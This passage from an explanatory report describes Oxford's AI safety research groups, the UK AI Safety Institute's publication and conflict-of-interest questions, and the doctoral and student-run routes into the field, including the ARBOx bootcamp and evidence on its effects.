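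AISI doesn't publish everything. It reports weaknesses to the companies, and the New York Times agreed not to name one system that had given its testers instructions for a biological weapon. Secrecy is sensible while a company fixes such a weakness, but outsiders can't tell whether the company ever did. Ministers may also influence what AISI publishes, since it published the November letter after Burnham asked it to. Working more closely with the security services could make AISI more secretive. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised AISI's turn towards defence and national security, mainly because advanced AI has weaknesses that could themselves endanger security.

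This matters to Oxford because academics normally have to publish. Davies's 13 papers show that a researcher can work at AISI and still publish a lot, including work on attacks that get past the strongest commercial safeguards, though readers can't tell from them what he had to leave out. On the other hand, joint posts might make AISI more independent, because a professor with a permanent university post can disagree with the government more openly than a civil servant can.

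Conflicts of interest could arise when the institute awards grants. Bibi and Torr received grants from it, and Gal, their co-author on the study of hijacked agents, has held a senior post there. Nothing suggests that he helped choose the projects, and in a small field almost any qualified judge will have worked with some of the applicants. Gal also advises a Japanese robotics company and many start-ups. The Taskforce said in 2023 that all appointments would comply with its department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but its report doesn't list anyone's interests, so readers can't check how the policy worked.

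AISI's leadership was too dependent on Oxford in early 2024, when the university supplied two of its three research directors, but it is much less so now. Most of AISI's grants have also gone elsewhere. The red team is the exception, because its leader and one of his two advisers come from the same research group. A student may find it hard to tell his supervisor that a test was badly designed, and people who trained together may overlook the same weakness. Two red teams that each had a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw would both miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the figure could be close to 20% if they thought alike. A second team from another university would therefore add more assurance than an equally skilled one from Oxford.

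## How do students enter the field at Oxford?

Students enter the field at Oxford either by taking a doctorate in one of the research groups or by joining short programmes that other students run. Former doctoral students now work on safety at Google DeepMind and have helped lead the International AI Safety Report. There is far less evidence about how much either route changes what people would have done anyway.

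### Applying for a doctorate

Oxford calls its doctorate a DPhil. According to the University of Oxford's *Prospective Students*, some students join a particular supervisor directly, while others join a centre for doctoral training, a specialised four-year programme. The centre closest to the safety groups is Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), which Maike Osborne directs. The University of Oxford's *Study Here* describes its four years:

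- In the first two terms, students take about 16 week-long courses, with lectures in the morning and laboratory work in the afternoon.
- They spend the rest of the first year on two research projects of 10 to 12 weeks, one with a company and one with an Oxford academic.
- At the start of the second year, they choose a supervisor and a topic.
- They later spend a summer placement in an industrial laboratory, and in the fourth year they help organise a workshop and review younger students' papers.

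This suits students who don't yet know whether they prefer writing proofs or working with language models, because those who join a supervisor directly have to decide sooner.

AIMS will accept applications for October 2027 entry until 27 January, according to the University of Oxford's *Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (EPSRC CDT)*. The University of Oxford's *Industry studentships* advertises two fully funded places. In one, supported by the software company MathWorks, a student supervised by Yarin Gal will measure uncertainty in code written by language models. The student will test whether a model's confidence predicts that the code compiles and that it is useful, since code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In the other, Osborne and Robert Trager will supervise work on technical AI governance, such as ways for outsiders to audit an AI system without access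 to private data. Applicants normally need a first-class or strong upper second-class degree in a technical subject, but not a master's.

For students who started in 2026 and qualified for home fees, AIMS offered £31,000 a year, £10,000 above the national minimum. In return, they spend up to ten days a year on activities such as promoting careers in technology. The extra money comes from a government pilot for 500 doctoral students, which tests whether higher pay makes a doctorate competitive with an entry-level job in industry.

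The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also offers studentships in technical AI governance, which students apply for through Engineering Science or Computer Science (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *How to Apply?*). In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about £4.25 million over four years for the programme, which also supports postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics (Good Ventures, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*).

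### What a doctoral student does

OATML pairs each new student with a current member and starts everyone on a project that covers the fundamentals, according to OATML's *How to Apply*. Jannik Kossen, later a co-author of the *Nature* study on semantic entropy, joined in 2020 with a master's degree in physics. Gal and Tom Rainforth, another Oxford academic, supervised him.

One of Kossen's first papers was about testing a model when correct labels are expensive. His method, active testing, selects the examples that should reveal most about the model, then corrects for the bias this selection introduces. Suppose one road photograph in ten shows snow, and a classifier gets 30% of the snowy ones wrong but only 2% of the others. Its true error rate is 4.8%. A tester who labels equal numbers of both kinds will find an error rate of 16%, but can recover the 4.8% by weighting each group by its share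 of all the photographs.

Kossen then studied how language models learn from examples in a prompt, and worked on semantic entropy towards the end of his doctorate. OATML's page on Jannik Kossen lists 11 papers, seven with him as first author. He also interned at DeepMind and worked as a student researcher at Google.

Undergraduates and master's students can also do supervised research projects in Christian Schroeder de Witt's lab. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Witt Lab Projects* reports that student work there has led to several conference papers and a prize for the best master's thesis.

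### From the OxAI Safety Hub to OAISI

The student-run route began in January 2022, when students founded a technical AI safety group that became known as the OxAI Safety Hub. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the founders report that between 24 and 73 people came to each of their nine talks, and that 65 signed up for an introductory reading course in 11 small groups. They also ran "Labs", research projects that took only about an hour of an expert supervisor's time each week, which makes them a practical way to train people if experienced supervisors are scarce.

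The current group is the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). According to its *About Us* page, OAISI was the OxAI Safety and Governance team until it became independent in summer 2024. That team was probably a later form of the Hub, since both belonged to OxAI, but the page doesn't mention the Hub by name. OAISI helps people set up reading groups and has held project evenings every Thursday in term at the Computer Science department, with a list of project ideas for people who don't have their own.

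The Labs may have continued outside Oxford as LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London that was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs. Its participants write a research paper in teams of three or four. It is not the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which has the same initials. According to LASR Labs, all five of its 2024 papers were accepted to workshops at NeurIPS, which are usually easier to get into than the main conference.

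### Two weeks at ARBOx

OAISI's best-known programme is the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), a two-week, full-time course. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB to be run in Oxford* announced its forerunner, a bootcamp for about ten people. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* gives the dates of the first ARBOx as 6 to 17 January 2025. The fourth ran from 28 June to 10 July 2026.

Applicants need basic linear algebra, Python programming and some knowledge of AI safety, but don't have to be Oxford students. The course is free, and OAISI provides lunch and accommodation for people from elsewhere. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4 deadline May 8th* says there are many more qualified applicants than places, but doesn't give the number of places or name the funder. Nineteen people answered a survey about the second course, so at least that many took part.

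The syllabus is a shortened version of ARENA, a bootcamp of about five weeks. A former teaching assistant gives the timetable of the second ARBOx in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. In the first week, participants spent a day on image networks, a day on transformers (the design behind most language models) and three days on interpretability (working out how a network's internal calculations produce its answers). In the second week, they spent two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project, such as trying to replicate a published experiment.

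Participants build GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch. Its main component is the attention head, which decides how much information each token should take from the tokens before it. The head gives every available token j a score s_j for how well it matches what the current token is looking for, and turns the scores into shares:

share of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

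Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat the cat" and the model has to predict the next word. If a head gives "sat" a score of 4 and the other four words a score of 0, "sat" gets 54.6/58.6, or 93% of the attention, and the model will probably predict "sat".

In a typical interpretability exercise, participants discover that two heads work together to find the right word. A head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "sat" is marked as coming after "cat". When "cat" appears a second time, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word with that mark and copies it.

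A participant can test this explanation by giving the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The model has about a one in 50,000 chance of predicting each token in the first copy, but an induction head lets it predict the second. She then switches that head off. If predictions of the second copy get much worse while other predictions hardly change, the head was probably doing the copying. If nothing changes, the explanation could still be right, because another head may also do the copying.

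### Where the routes meet

Some people belong to both the student group and one of the research groups. OAISI lists Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a doctoral student in Computer Science, as a committee member. He was a teaching assistant on Fazl Barez's *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day Oxford course in October 2025 with guest lectures by Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda.

The table shows what five former doctoral students did next.

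| Former student | Oxford group or centre | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Farquhar | OATML | Senior research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team |
| Lewis Smith | AIMS | Trained models at the company Cohere, then joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team |
| Clare Lyle | OATML | Researcher at Google DeepMind |
| Tim Rudner | OATML | Assistant professor at the University of Toronto |
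| Sören Mindermann | OATML | Scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report |

Mindermann's doctorate, from 2019 to 2023, covered machine learning and its political and economic effects. Gal and Allan Dafoe supervised him, and Oxford and DeepMind jointly funded the doctorate, according to OATML's *Sören Mindermann*. He then worked with Bengio on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations backed, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*. He advised Bengio on planning the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ben Bucknall of Oxford was in the writing group for an update by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025).

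Some students had already begun careers in AI safety before their doctorates at Oxford. Xander Davies founded a student safety group at Harvard and was on AISI's founding team before he began his doctorate. Mindermann had worked at two centres concerned with AI safety, in Berkeley and Oxford, before he joined OATML.

### Do the programmes work?

ARBOx alumni have found good positions, though ARBOx may not have helped them do so. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a teaching assistant who works at the research programme MATS, counts at least four alumni who went on to selective fellowships: one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS. Its author suspects that all four had a very good chance of getting in without ARBOx, because these programmes look for the same kind of person. If so, ARBOx mainly signals to other programmes that someone is promising.

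OAISI's president, James Lester, disagrees. In an OAISI survey, participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills, and they rated its value as a signal much lower. People with more research experience found it no less useful for their skills. Lester thinks much of the benefit is confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which would explain how such a short course could make a difference. Of the 19 people who answered the survey on the second course, 14 were happy with its length and five wanted a longer one.

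The survey is good evidence that participants liked the course and felt they had learned something, but weak evidence of how much they learned. Lester himself warns that such reports can mislead. Participants may also not notice how much a place on a selective course helps their next application. When Lester wrote, OAISI was following up participants after six months. The follow-up will show whether they still value the course, but not what would have happened without it.

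A better test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. An ARENA organiser says in the same discussion that ARENA has done this in unpublished work and found that attending has an effect, but concedes that signalling could also explain the result.

Such comparisons are also imprecise when a course is small. Suppose 12 of 20 ARBOx participants (60%) later work in AI safety, as do 10 of 20 applicants (50%) who narrowly missed out. ARBOx would appear to raise the chance of working in AI safety by 10 percentage points, but the margin of error would be about 31 points. Each group would need about 190 people for a 10-point difference to exceed the margin of error.

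OAISI could find out much more easily whether its course teaches skills or mainly serves as a signal of ability. Since it has more qualified applicants than places, it could admit borderline applicants by lottery and, a few months later, give everyone in the lottery the same practical task, such as finding the attention heads responsible for some behaviour in an unfamiliar model. A marker who didn't know who had attended could then grade the results, and comparing the two groups could show whether the course had taught anything lasting.

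*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that ARENA's exercises with one correct answer don't teach people to design experiments, and suggests a series of week-long research projects instead. A former ARENA participant adds that AI coding tools now handle many of the details in the exercises. Lester would welcome such projects after a bootcamp, but not as a replacement for one. His position seems right for beginners, who would struggle to design an experiment on a model they don't understand, but less convincing for participants who have already done research.

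### Recruitment, effective altruism and company jobs

The founders of the 2022 group worried about narrow recruitment. They aimed their events at people interested in AI and acknowledged that this made the audience less diverse in its thinking. On average, 69% of the people at their talks had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OAISI planned a second ARBOx stream in 2026 for people without technical training, but dropped it.

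Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, has also shaped the student groups. Open Philanthropy gave £10,540 to support the Hub as part of its work on "growing and empowering the EA community". According to Good Ventures, it later recommended £23,575 for OAISI's office access, but this grant was listed under a heading about global catastrophic risks. Lester says he became concerned about extreme risks from AI through effective altruism.

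The 2022 founders responded to this kind of worry by pointing to their results. They had launched within an AI society rather than an effective altruism one, reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach had, and found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism. They have since said they no longer endorse everything in that account. Their results suggest that students don't need to share effective altruism's outlook to join, but the group's priorities are still narrower than the university's. OAISI focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, so a student mainly concerned about chatbots giving bad medical advice might have more in common with researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute.

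Another worry is that safety training supplies skilled staff to the companies that build the most powerful systems. OAISI names Anthropic among its alumni's employers and presents this as a success. Doctoral students also have close ties to companies through placements and sometimes funding. People who take company jobs can still do open research. Farquhar, for example, published the semantic entropy study with Oxford colleagues while at DeepMind. But Smith worked on the team that trained Cohere's models and moved to interpretability only later. To judge whether the programmes add to safety research, OAISI would need to record what its alumni work on as well as who employs them.
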